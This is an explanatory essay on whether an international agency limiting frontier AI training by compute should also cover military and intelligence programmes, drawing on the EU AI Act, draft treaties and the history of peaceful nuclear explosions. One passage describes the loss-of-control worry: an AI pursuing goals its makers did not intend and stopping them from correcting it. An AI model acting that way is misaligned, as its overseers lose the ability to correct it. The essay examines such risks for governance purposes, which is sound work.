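# International control of frontier AI training by computing power, with military and intelligence programmes included

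## What does it mean to define an agency's reach by computing power?

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. During training, computers adjust these numbers little by little until the model performs well on its training data. Training the most capable models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Since 2023 a number of researchers have proposed that an international agency should supervise or forbid the largest training runs, and many of them have used the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, as a template. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early attempt to draft the legal text. Some companies have taken up the underlying idea. OpenAI suggested a threshold of capability or computing resources as a starting point in May 2023, according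 to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues.

An international agency that controls AI training needs a rule for which training it has authority over. The rule can be based on the training's purpose or on how much computing power it uses, and this choice determines whether armed forces and intelligence services come under the agency.

### One training run, three owners

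Suppose three organisations in the same country each train a model on 100,000 chips, using 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). A company wants to sell access to its model, the defence ministry wants help with logistics and with directing drones, and the intelligence agency wants to translate and sort intercepted messages. This scale is realistic. Epoch AI, which keeps a database of AI models, estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model in its data to pass 10^26 operations. It projects that about 30 such models will exist by the start of 2027.

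Much existing law would treat the three runs differently because it has a purpose-based scope, meaning that authority depends on what an activity is for. This lets lawmakers leave out military work. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is an example that also contains a computing threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) explains that the Act presumes a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its training exceeds 10^25 operations, and that the provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents. But Article 2 exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If the country in the example belonged to the Union, the company would owe all of these duties on a model it put on the European market, but the ministry and the intelligence agency would not.

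The EU AI Act's military exclusion depends on a model's purpose, regardless of who owns it. Recital 24 applies the exclusion to both public and private bodies, so a model that a company trains solely for the armed forces falls outside the Act, just as it would if the armed forces trained it themselves. The Act would presumably cover a defence ministry's model that also served the tax office, since its purpose would no longer be exclusively military.

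The same kind of line appears in international law. The Council of Europe's convention on AI covers neither national security activities nor national defence, as the European Commission (2025) explained in its proposal for a Council decision on the treaty. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports similar exemptions across its sample. Proposals for new international arrangements can share this limit. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) cites one by Trager, Harack and colleagues titled *International governance of civilian AI*.

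Purpose-blind jurisdiction is authority that depends on a measurable feature of an activity, such as its computing power, rather than on its civilian or military purpose. An agency with such authority would reach all three runs or none of them, because all three are the same size. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed example from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Under the MIRI draft, each state promises not to conduct training above a fixed number of operations, which binds its own ministries, and not to permit "any entity within its jurisdiction" to do so, which binds companies. The article on training has no exception for defence. It would prohibit all three runs, since each is a hundred times larger than its ceiling of 10^24 operations.

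| Training run of 10^26 operations | Purpose-based rule that exempts military and security work | Purpose-blind rule with a limit below 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Company, for public sale | Within reach | Within reach |
| Company, solely for the armed forces | Outside | Within reach |
| Defence ministry | Outside | Within reach |
| Intelligence agency | Outside | Within reach |
| Any of them, for mixed civilian and military use | Depends on the wording of the exemption | Within reach |

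The mixed case in the last row is probably becoming more common. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) points out that military systems increasingly rely on publicly available cloud computing and general-purpose models, which makes it hard to draw a boundary between civilian and military assets. A purpose-based agency has to draw that boundary before it can act.

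The MIRI draft lets its agency take purpose into account by granting exceptions for activities it considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. A government still could not exempt its own training run simply by declaring it military. A purpose-blind rule also leaves small projects unregulated, including military ones. A ministry that trains a modest model to recognise aircraft in photographs, well below the limit, has no obligations to the agency, whatever it plans to do with the model.

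### Counting the operations

The usual unit for the size of a training run is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on numbers with fractional parts. The unit for the speed of a chip or a cluster of chips is FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Pistillo and colleagues compare total FLOP to the distance a car has travelled and FLOP/s to its speed. A slow cluster can perform as many operations as a fast one if it runs for longer.

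Because chips differ in speed, rules convert them into a common unit. One H100-equivalent is the computing speed of one H100, a widely used AI chip from NVIDIA. The MIRI draft sets this speed at 989 trillion FLOP/s, just under 10^15, for arithmetic on 16-bit numbers. Ten thousand chips that each run at twice that speed count as 20,000 H100-equivalents.

The size of a training run then follows from four factors:

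**total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × share of peak achieved × seconds**

The formula includes the third factor because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or for an earlier step of the calculation to finish. Erben and colleagues put the share of peak speed achieved in training language models at 20% to 60%, while Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the methods behind its database, gives 30% to 50% as typical of large runs. The European Commission (2025) adopted the formula in guidelines for companies that must estimate their own training compute, and accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%. None of the four factors refers to who owns the chips or why the run is done.

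Take the run that the three organisations have in common, and let each of the 100,000 H100-equivalents deliver about 10^15 useful FLOP/s, "useful" meaning what remains after the waiting:

- 100,000 × 10^15 FLOP/s = 10^20 FLOP/s for the whole cluster
- 10^26 FLOP ÷ 10^20 FLOP/s = 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days

Twelve days is fast for this run, because it assumes that each H100 does 10^15 FLOP/s of useful work, which is slightly more than its peak in 16-bit arithmetic. To reach that rate, the operator has to use a less precise 8-bit format, which roughly doubles the peak, and then achieve about half of the new peak. In 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of peak, the same run takes about 29 days. The total is 10^26 FLOP either way if the rule counts an 8-bit operation as a whole operation, as the Commission's guidelines and the MIRI draft do. Otherwise, a developer could reduce a run's counted total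 by changing its number format.

An inspector who knows more about the model than about the chips can estimate total FLOP another way. For most language models, the total is close to six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (the word fragments that make up the training text). Erben and colleagues checked this shortcut against a fuller calculation for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters. The shortcut gave 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and the fuller calculation 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. They recommend comparing the result with the chip-based figure. If the chip-based figure is three times what the declared model could have needed, the operator would need to explain the difference.

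### The stages of training

Developers train a model in stages, and a rule has to specify which stages count towards the total. Pre-training comes first and is usually the largest stage. During it, the model learns general patterns from a very large dataset. Post-training adapts an existing model. It includes fine-tuning, which continues training on a smaller, more specialised dataset, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. The defence ministry in the example might skip pre-training and post-train someone else's published model on classified reports.

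Pistillo and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% of the computing power of the original training. That figure may be a poor guide to newer models. Erben and colleagues warn that pre-training used to account for most gains in capability, but that this link has weakened as developers put more computing power into later stages and into the model's reasoning while it answers.

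No agreed standard exists for what "training compute" includes. According to Pistillo and colleagues, published estimates typically cover only the final pre-training run. The Commission's guidelines also count fine-tuning and the generation of private artificial training data, but exclude exploratory experiments that produce only knowledge for the engineers. The MIRI draft sets a separate, lower limit for post-training, which also covers further training of models that existed before the agreement.

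Inference is running a trained model without changing it, as when a user types a question and the model produces an answer. A single inference takes far less computation than a training run. Pistillo and colleagues quote an estimate that training GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP and one inference about 3 × 10^11. On those figures, training took as much computation as a trillion inferences. But a popular service can run that many, and over a model's life, running it may take several orders of magnitude more computation than training it.

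### Three things a rule can measure

A limit on training compute applies to the total FLOP used to make a model. A limit on chip holdings applies to how much computing speed an owner has in one place or one network, whatever the chips are doing. A limit on capability applies to what the finished model can do, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems.

All three can apply regardless of purpose, and a treaty can combine them. The MIRI draft uses training compute and chip holdings. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit capability, but nobody can yet confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. The draft's two limits support each other because, in the formula, chips multiplied by time give operations, so keeping unsupervised clusters small makes large unsupervised runs very slow. The draft allows an owner up to 16 H100-equivalents without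 supervision. At the speed assumed above, a cluster of that size would need about 200 years to reach 10^26 FLOP.

### Making a model and using one

An agency with authority over the making of a model can demand notice of a pre-training or post-training run, inspect the run, approve it or forbid it. Authority over the use of a model would cover inference, including who may run the model and for which tasks. An agency can have one without the other, and the MIRI draft mostly claims authority over making. Owners may go on running existing models, and monitoring starts by checking whether their chips are training a model or only running one. Scher and colleagues favour this limit partly because controls on inference would have to be more invasive. They also argue that such controls would become unavoidable if someone had already trained a model that could do catastrophic harm merely by running,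 which is part of the case for halting training before that happens.

In practice, work on a model counts as making if it changes the parameters and as use if it does not. Fine-tuning a model on target photographs is therefore making, even when it takes too little computation to fall under any limit. Writing better instructions for a model, or connecting it to a database of satellite images, is use. Some computation is harder to classify. A model that writes practice problems for training another model is performing inference, yet the Commission's guidelines count that computation towards the size of the new model if the problems are not publicly accessible.

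A rule on use is also much harder to write without considering purpose. An agency could limit the volume of inference without asking what it was for. But governments might want to ban models from selecting targets without human approval, and enforcing that ban requires someone to find out what a model is doing and for whom.

Under the MIRI draft, the defence ministry in the example could not carry out its training run of 10^26 FLOP. It could still use a model trained before the agreement to plan supply routes, read intercepted messages or propose targets, and the agency would have no ground to object under the limits on training.

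## Why would the rule make no exception for military training?

A defence ministry that has to give up a training run will ask why a rule aimed at companies racing for customers should bind it too. The argument for binding it has four steps:

1. The danger comes from the trained system, whoever trains it.
2. Civilian and military runs use the same chips and methods, so an inspector cannot tell them apart.
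3. A military exemption would therefore let a state continue a forbidden run under another name.
4. Rival states will expect this, and will not restrain their own programmes.

### Testing the argument

Scher and colleagues worry most about loss of control, meaning that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend and is capable enough to stop them from correcting it. Nobody can yet tell from a trained model's parameters how it will act in situations unlike its training. A defence ministry would use the same training process and so have the same problem. Military secrecy might keep the model off the public internet, which would help, but the ministry might also connect it to weapons or intelligence networks, where a failure could do more harm.

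How much weight this deserves depends on how likely loss of control is, and researchers disagree widely about that. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. These answers are opinions about systems that nobody had built at the time.

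The ministry has a better reply if the danger is misuse by criminals or terrorists. A model that can help make a biological weapon is dangerous largely because many people can use it, and few people can use a model in a classified facility unless somebody steals it. But this reply does not address misuse by governments. Scher and colleagues also list mass surveillance and police-state oppression among the risks of advanced AI, and a security exemption would free the agencies best placed to engage in them.

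An inspector usually cannot tell a military training run from a civilian one. The inspector cannot infer a model's purpose from the chips or the number of operations, and pre-training on general text looks much the same for a chatbot as for a model that will sort intercepted messages. The difference may appear only in post-training or in use. An inspector who could read the training data would notice a million labelled photographs of tanks, but these would not prove that the model was only for military use, since a state could add them to the training data of a general-purpose model. A military exemption would also normally keep inspectors away from the data. The agency would then have to accept the government's word that a run was military, or ask to see the data the exemption was meant to protect.

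Some existing wording would make it easy to relabel civilian training as military. Companies can claim the European Union's military exclusion as well as ministries can, and the only limit on abuse is that the system must be "exclusively" for military use. That safeguard suits a law about products on a market, but it would do little for a treaty that forbids training, because the model would already exist by the time its owner announced a civilian use for it.

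*Potential loopholes in new European legislation*, a post by the civil-society group ECNL and the campaign Stop Killer Robots, warns that governments could use intrusive AI whenever they invoke "national security". An article on Verfassungsblog, a blog on constitutional law, adds that national security and public security are hard to separate in practice. Both are warnings about how governments might read the law, and neither documents a government that relabelled a training run. Relabelling would also make the developer give up civilian customers for as long as the label lasts, but a state that wants the strongest possible model for its own use would probably accept that.

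Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips, even under a treaty with no exemptions. With a military exemption, neither would need to hide anything, because military training of any size would be legal, and each government would have to plan for the other doing it. A government that held back its own programme would be acting alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

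Without an exemption, any training run above the limit is a violation, so an accuser doesn't have to prove what the run was for. Removing the exemption does not create trust, however. Scher and colleagues think their proposed agreement might still fail if member countries back secret projects inside their borders.

### Which worry does each step depend on?

| Step in the argument | Loss of control | Misuse by criminals or terrorists | Arms race between states |
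|---|---|---|---|
| Who trains the model is irrelevant | Largely holds | Mostly fails, because access matters | Fails, but military models are the main danger |
| Inspectors cannot check a military label | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| An exemption invites relabelling | Holds | Holds, but does less harm while the model stays secret | Holds |
| Rivals will not restrain themselves | Holds | Mostly fails | Holds |

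Only the claim that it doesn't matter who trains a model depends on loss of control being the main worry. Someone who fears an arms race would reject that claim but still want the rule to cover military training runs, because those are the runs a rival fears most.

Someone who mainly fears criminals' use of AI has much less reason to insist that the rule cover military training. A government benefits from keeping a model that can design pathogens out of public hands, whatever its rival's army is training. Scher and colleagues say that people who do not worry about loss of control may still support a halt to AI development because it would also reduce other risks. That seems right, but some of those people could reasonably prefer a halt that applied only to companies.

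### The case for a civilian-only rule

A civilian-only rule may be attainable much sooner. SecurityWeek's *The AI Convention*, a trade-press article on the Council of Europe's treaty, describes the treaty's exemptions as the usual kind "necessary to satisfy multiple nations". That is one journalist's judgement, but it fits the history of the EU AI Act, whose negotiators, according to Verfassungsblog, settled the military exclusion in the final stage of their talks. Scher and colleagues themselves wrote in 2025 that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to any kind of halt.

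If the choice is between a rule for companies soon and a rule for everybody much later, the rule for companies could prevent more harm. It would also cover most of the largest training runs at first, provided that companies still conduct them. Scher and colleagues thought there were probably no large secret state-run AI facilities when they wrote. But this advantage would last only as long as governments left the training to companies, and the exemption would give governments a reason to do it themselves.

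Including armed forces in the treaty could also undermine civilian compliance. If a major power's military were found to have trained above the limit for years, companies would ask why they should keep obeying, and the agency's inspectors might lose authority at civilian sites where the rule had been working. Under a civilian-only treaty, the same military training would not have been a violation.

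Drafters could reduce this risk by putting the military obligations in a separate agreement, so that either agreement could survive if the other collapsed. Scher and colleagues expect the contents of their draft to be split across several agreements in practice. They also propose adopting it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. A rule covering only companies could be one such stage if it committed states to negotiate on military training by a fixed date. A permanent exemption would be harder to undo, because several governments might have large programmes to defend by the time anyone reopened the question.

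### A compute threshold does not settle who is covered

A law can regulate AI models by the number of operations used to train them and still exempt the armed forces. Pistillo and colleagues recommend treating a compute threshold as a filter that triggers further scrutiny. Who must undergo that scrutiny depends on a separate scope clause.

In the EU AI Act, the compute threshold and the military exclusion work independently. The presumption about models above 10^25 FLOP is in Article 51, and the military exclusion is in Article 2(3), which also leaves member states' powers over national security untouched. Under the 2024 text of Article 51, reproduced on the website of DATUREX, a German data-protection firm, the Commission can amend the threshold without the legislature passing a new Act. Even if the Commission cut it to 10^20 FLOP, an intelligence agency's own model would still be outside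 the Act.

The EU's July 2026 amendment to the Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), changed other paragraphs of Article 2 but not the one that excludes military systems.

The Council of Europe's convention has no compute threshold, and its Article 3 excludes both national security and national defence. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the treatment of national security a "blanket exemption". That slightly overstates it, since the European Commission notes that security agencies must still respect international human rights law and democratic institutions. The exclusion of national defence follows the Council of Europe's founding statute. The convention also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human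 rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exclusion applies whatever the system's purpose, so it would also cover much of a company's training.

The European Union's legislators justified excluding military AI partly on the ground that public international law is the more appropriate framework for it. But the Council of Europe's convention, which is part of public international law, also excludes national defence.

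Under the US Constitution, a state cannot ordinarily regulate the federal government's own operations. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024, SB 1047, for models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million worth of computing to train, but the governor vetoed it, as Pistillo and colleagues recount. California and New York have since enacted frontier AI laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Neither law could put a training run by the Pentagon or an intelligence agency under state supervision, whatever threshold it used. Whether such a law covers a company that trains a model under a federal defence contract depends on its wording and on federal law.

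### Should an international consortium be exempt?

Even states that accept a limit for their own armed forces may want someone to be allowed to exceed it. Miotti (2023) proposed one such exception in *Taking control*. Governments would set up a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), where AGI means artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches humans across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Nobody outside the consortium could train a model above 10^24 FLOP. Because the exception is for a named institution rather than a purpose, the ban would still apply to national armies as well as companies.

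Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, want a single developer because safer designs tend to be slower to build and less capable, which gives competing developers a reason to avoid them. A developer without competitors could accept the delay. MAGIC would begin with models no more capable than existing ones, move on to stronger models only after proving the earlier ones safe, and stop if it could not. It would work in one of the most secure facilities on Earth and share benefits such as medical discoveries among the member states. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that concentrating the research could slow it down. They do not discuss whether governments would agree to the ban on everyone else.

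Opponents of the exemption want "zero exceptions". They argue that if nobody knows how to build these systems safely, which is the case for a cap, then an international laboratory is no safer a place to build one than OpenAI or the US military. They also see a dilemma in where to set the limit. If it is so low that crossing it is certainly harmless, states will want to cross it for their own critical projects, but if it is high enough that crossing it might be dangerous, it might be dangerous for the consortium too. And they think people can accept a limit only if it also binds groups considered more "responsible".

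This applies the argument for covering military runs to a civilian body with good intentions, and anyone who uses that argument against a defence ministry needs a reason not to apply it to MAGIC. The best reason is probably that much of the danger comes from haste, which a monopoly would reduce. The dilemma also leaves some middle ground. A cap of 10^24 FLOP is well below the size of models that companies already run, so a consortium could study models between the two without training anything larger than what already exists. But a defence ministry could ask for the same permission on the same grounds.

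Later proposals were more cautious about an exemption. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) includes none in its general ban. It would have a future agency research highly powerful systems, and it allows the cap to end if the agency finds compelling evidence that it can build human-level AI safely. Scher and colleagues reject a joint project for now, arguing that no international body knows how to make advanced AI safe either, but they mention a globally monitored development project as one possible condition for lifting the restrictions later.

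## Has a technology ever been controlled whatever its purpose?

The closest precedent is the control of nuclear explosions. Between 1961 and 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union set off nuclear explosives to dig craters, release natural gas and create underground storage space. For much of that time, international law treated these "peaceful nuclear explosions" differently from weapons tests, although the devices were much the same. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids both, but it has never entered into force.

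### What the explosions were for

The US Atomic Energy Commission, which also ran the country's nuclear weapons programme, set up Project Plowshare in 1957. Its scientists saw nuclear explosives as a cheap substitute for dynamite and bulldozers. "We were talking about major projects, like a Panama Canal," the physicist Milo Nordyke told The World (2017), a US radio programme. Scientists at his laboratory in Livermore, California, calculated that 520 explosions could cut a canal through the Negev desert, although the magazine Distillations calls this more a thought experiment than a plan. A new canal across Central America was a more serious prospect. In 1965 President Johnson appointed a commission to study one, and Plowshare worked on ways to dig it until the commission reported in 1970.

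The largest digging experiment was the Sedan test of 1962, a 104-kiloton explosion 194 metres under the Nevada desert. A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tonnes of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 16 kilotons. Nordyke (1998), in *The Soviet Program for Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Explosions*, counts 12 American field experiments, six to make craters and six contained underground. Another 16 explosions at the Nevada weapons test site were mainly for developing special devices or creating new heavy elements.

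Three of the contained explosions broke up rock around gas deposits. The wells produced much more gas than ordinary wells nearby, but the gas contained tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. Plowshare's scientists expected the gas to expose customers to less than 1% of the radiation they already got from natural sources. By the early 1970s, however, it was clear that the American public was unlikely to accept any radioactive product, and a profitable scheme would have needed hundreds of such wells. The government ended Plowshare in 1977 without putting any application into industrial use.

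The Soviet Union started later but set off far more explosions. Nordyke counts 122 between 1965 and 1988, most of them between 2 and 20 kilotons. Geologists used the shock waves from 39 of them to study the Earth's crust and upper mantle. Another 25 made cavities for underground storage, and five put out fires at gas wells. The first, in January 1965, had a yield of 140 kilotons and left a crater 408 metres across in the dry bed of the Chagan River in Kazakhstan. The crater filled with meltwater and still supplied water for cattle when Nordyke wrote. Only five of the 13 applications that the Soviet programme studied reached industrial use, according to Nordyke, who had worked on Plowshare and had no obvious reason to play down the benefits.

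### How the treaties handled the exception

In the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The treaty covers "any nuclear weapon test explosion, or any other nuclear explosion" (FCDO, 1964), and the last four words extended the ban to peaceful explosions. Underground explosions remained legal if no radioactive debris crossed the borders of the country conducting them. Physics Today describes this condition as a risk to Plowshare, the American programme for peaceful nuclear explosions, because an explosion that digs a crater also throws radioactive material into the air.

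The Chagan explosion tested this condition. About 20% of its radioactivity escaped, and both the United States and Japan detected some of it over Japan. The US government took the explosion for a weapons test that had leaked and asked for an explanation. The Soviet government replied that the explosion had been deep underground and that too little had escaped to reach another country. After a few more exchanges the two governments dropped the matter, and nobody enforced the treaty. The Americans had apparently misjudged the explosion's purpose, but the rule worked as intended, because the purpose did not affect whether the Soviet Union had broken the treaty.

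The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 applied the same approach to possession. Article I forbids the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to transfer "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices" to anyone. Under Article II, all other members promise not to make or acquire them, even for peaceful uses such as digging harbours. The five could keep theirs, so the limits on possession depend on who owns a device but not on what it is for.

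In exchange, Article V promised the other members access to any benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, which a nuclear-weapon state would carry out for them. Acronym's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), a report on the later test-ban negotiations, attributes this promise to Soviet insistence. At the time, Spinrad wrote of "dramatic benefits" and worldwide interest in *Possibilities for Peaceful Nuclear Explosives*, an article for the bulletin of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). But no country without nuclear weapons ever asked for such an explosion.

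Two regional treaties show how much can depend on a definition. The Treaty of Tlatelolco (1967), which bans nuclear weapons from Latin America and the Caribbean, defines a weapon partly by whether its characteristics are "appropriate for use for warlike purposes". Its Article 18 permits peaceful explosions, even with devices similar to those in weapons. Argentina and Brazil took this to mean that they could build such devices themselves. The United States replied that any nuclear explosive would meet the definition of a weapon, because the technology was the same. The Treaty of Rarotonga (1985), which covers the South Pacific, prevents this dispute by banning any explosive device capable of releasing nuclear energy, "irrespective of the purpose for which it could be used". Argentina and Brazil gave up peaceful explosions in a joint agreement in 1991, giving as their reason that nobody could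 yet distinguish peaceful devices from weapons.

India, which never joined the NPT, exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert in May 1974 and called the explosion peaceful. The device's plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Raja Ramanna, who had directed the project, said in 1997 that the device had been a bomb.

Less than two months after India's test, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited their underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons. Article III left peaceful explosions to a separate agreement. Without that agreement, either country could have exploded a 500-kiloton warhead away from its test sites and claimed it was for excavation. According to the Ford Library's *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, the US government did not seek ratification until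 the second agreement was ready, because the first treaty would have been incomplete without it.

The second agreement followed in 1976. NTI's copy of the text, *PNE Treaty* (1976), sets the same limit of 150 kilotons for any single peaceful explosion. Engineers could fire several explosives within seconds of one another, up to a total of 1,500 kilotons, if the other side could measure each one. According to a briefing for NATO allies in the State Department's *Telegram 95986 From the Department of State to the Mission in Geneva*, under the two treaties every explosion at a declared weapons test site counted as a weapons test, and an explosion anywhere else had to have a peaceful application.

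The treaty thus kept a test of purpose, but the size limit did not depend on it. The government carrying out an explosion had to announce its purpose, place, date and planned yield in advance. The other government's rights grew with the planned yield:

| Planned total yield | What the other government could do |
|---|---|
| Up to 100 kilotons | Check the announced data with its own remote sensing, without sending observers |
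| 100 to 150 kilotons | Send observers if both governments agreed that they were needed |
| 150 to 500 kilotons, in a group | Send observers and measure the yield of each explosion on site |
| 500 to 1,500 kilotons, in a group | Also install seismometers to help detect an undeclared extra explosion |

Observers could also check whether the buildings and equipment on site fitted the stated purpose. The State Department called the decision to admit observers a breakthrough, because the Soviet Union had never before agreed to on-site observation on its own territory. But the treaty did not enter into force until December 1990, after both programmes of peaceful explosions had ended, so its observers never attended one.

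When negotiations on a complete nuclear test ban began in Geneva in 1994, China wanted to keep peaceful nuclear explosions legal. Its ambassador, Sha Zukang, argued that a populous developing country with little energy and few minerals per person could not give up a promising technology forever. He proposed strict approval procedures and on-site international monitoring. Iran suggested allowing a peaceful explosion in exceptional cases if four-fifths of the treaty's members approved. Acronym reports that some delegations liked this idea because it would let China save face and they expected that no explosion would ever get enough votes.

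Canada found the wording that China eventually accepted. Article I of the treaty bans "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", with no exception. Article VIII allows a conference, normally ten years after the treaty enters into force, to consider permitting peaceful underground explosions. All members at that conference would have to agree. They would then need to draft an amendment that ruled out any military benefit, and a single vote against it at a second conference would defeat it. Acronym notes that this procedure is stricter than the one for any other amendment. The NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026) reproduces both articles.

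### Why the exception failed

The 1976 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union held peaceful nuclear explosions to the same size limits as weapons tests. A nuclear device that can dig a canal can also destroy a city, and the negotiators spent considerable effort looking for a way to allow larger peaceful explosions without giving either side knowledge useful for weapons. According to the State Department, the limits were equal because the negotiators found no way to separate the technology of peaceful devices from that of weapons.

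Designers learn from any nuclear explosion whether their device works, even if its purpose is civilian. In 1976 the United States and the Soviet Union tried to limit this by agreeing that testing a new device was not a peaceful application, and that no test facilities or instruments could be attached to a peaceful explosion. But a government that announced a yield of 100 kilotons and measured 100 kilotons would still learn that its design was sound. China's proposal for on-site monitoring had the same weakness, because an inspector could confirm that the engineers were digging a reservoir but could not stop the designers from learning whether the device worked.

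The same people also worked on both kinds of device. A weapons designer headed the Soviet programme, and the two main weapons laboratories developed its explosives. In 1996 Japan, Canada, Australia and Germany opposed an exception partly because they feared it would give the nuclear powers an excuse to keep their design teams and laboratories at work indefinitely.

Outsiders struggled to verify a stated purpose even decades later. In 1969 and 1970 Soviet engineers set off three explosions on the Mangyshlak Plateau, between the Caspian and Aral Seas, officially to study craters that might hold water. Two produced craters, but Nordyke found no report of anyone trying to use them. Newspapers later claimed the real aim was to find a site for testing very large weapons. Nordyke could not confirm this but thought it fitted the history of Soviet testing, since the existing sites were poorly suited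 to such tests and the military opened a new one in 1972.

These objections were decades old by 1996, so they cannot fully explain why the exception ended then. In 1958 the head of the Soviet delegation at a conference in Geneva attacked Plowshare as a "cover" for continued bomb tests, but his government began its own programme seven years later. In 1976 both governments accepted that they could not tell peaceful devices from weapons, but they kept the right to carry out peaceful explosions.

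By 1996 the right to carry out peaceful nuclear explosions had lost much of its value. The United States had given up its programme because the public did not accept it and industry had little interest. The Soviet Union had found more uses for the explosions than the United States, but it ended its programme in 1989 as part of a halt to weapons testing. In 1995 a committee of NPT members concluded that the benefits promised in Article V had not materialised, although China objected in debate. When the 1996 treaty banned peaceful explosions, no country was carrying them out and only China was arguing to keep them.

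This weakens the precedent for AI. In 1976, governments that could not distinguish peaceful nuclear explosions from weapons tests agreed to equal limits on both, while the exception for peaceful explosions still had some value to them. They agreed to abolish the exception only after it had lost most of its value. The NPT is a partial counterexample, because many countries gave up the right to build their own nuclear explosives when hopes for peaceful explosions were at their highest. But they received a promise of access in return, and the countries that already had nuclear explosives kept them.

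### An earlier plan that sorted activities by danger

The idea of basing control on danger is older than any of these treaties. The Acheson–Lilienthal report, which the US government published in March 1946, argued that inspectors could not enforce a mere promise to use atomic energy peacefully, because a country takes many of the same steps to fuel a reactor as to build a bomb.

The 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal Report divided nuclear activities into dangerous and safe ones. An international Atomic Development Authority would own or manage uranium mines and the plants that enriched uranium or made plutonium, whatever the products were for. Countries and companies could do safer work, such as using radioactive isotopes in medicine, under the Authority's supervision. A government could not run its own enrichment plant, even if it declared the plant civilian. If inspectors found one outside the Authority's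 control, its existence would be a violation, and they would not have to prove what the owner intended.

A training limit based on computing power has the same advantage. The MIRI draft would ban all training above the limit, whereas MAGIC would assign it to an international body, as the Acheson–Lilienthal plan proposed for dangerous nuclear work.

The plan never came into effect. Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946, adding penalties that no member of the Security Council could veto. The Soviet Union rejected this and wanted the United States to give up its bombs first. The panel had also been too optimistic about "denaturing" plutonium. It thought that mixing in other forms of the element would make the plutonium very hard to use in bombs, so that reactors containing it could count as safe. Like a list of dangerous activities, a limit on FLOP would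 need revision as knowledge improves.

### How far the comparison holds for AI

Nuclear test controls were aimed mainly at weapons tests, and the exception was for civilian engineers. Most existing AI law does the reverse, targeting companies and exempting the armed forces. The same reasoning applies, because an inspector who cannot verify a stated purpose cannot verify it whether the exemption is civilian or military. The politics are much harder for AI, because a defence ministry that accepted a training limit would lose something it considered important to national survival, while the Soviet gas industry lost a convenient way to make storage cavities.

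Nuclear law still has an exception for some military uses. Under the IAEA's standard inspection agreement with NPT members, a state may withdraw nuclear material from inspection for a military use other than explosives, such as submarine fuel. Governments wanted to keep that option open. A defence ministry seeking an exemption from an AI treaty could cite this exception as a precedent, and it is probably closer to the ministry's case than the ban on peaceful nuclear explosions is.

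The nuclear powers were willing to sign the test ban even though it restrained their armed forces. They had already carried out about 2,000 explosions and could keep the weapons they had developed. The MIRI draft would similarly let owners keep running existing models. But India refused to sign the test ban, and a country without strong models of its own might likewise object to a limit that froze its rivals' lead.

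The benefits at stake also differ greatly. China was defending a technology that had disappointed both countries that tried it. Large AI models already have many users, including armed forces, and further training might produce better models. A government could reasonably demand more for giving up those benefits than China received in Article VIII. That article may still be a useful model for drafters, because it let China sign without conceding the point forever and allowed no exceptions to the rule unless every member agreed to change it.

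A complete ban on explosions also has the advantage of a fairly natural boundary, though negotiators took time to agree on it. In 1995 the US Defense Department pushed for a 500-tonne threshold, while Indonesia proposed banning even weapons tests that involved no explosion. The negotiators settled on zero yield. Nobody has identified an equally natural boundary for training compute. A limit of 10^24 FLOP is a chosen number, more like the 150-kiloton limit of the 1970s.

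Nuclear explosions shake the ground, and instruments can record the tremor thousands of kilometres away. The test-ban organisation in Vienna had 307 certified monitoring facilities in September 2025, and its network can identify explosions above roughly 500 tonnes of TNT equivalent. A training run produces no such signal. A large data centre is visible from space and draws a great deal of power, but an observer can't tell from either whether its chips are training a model or running one.

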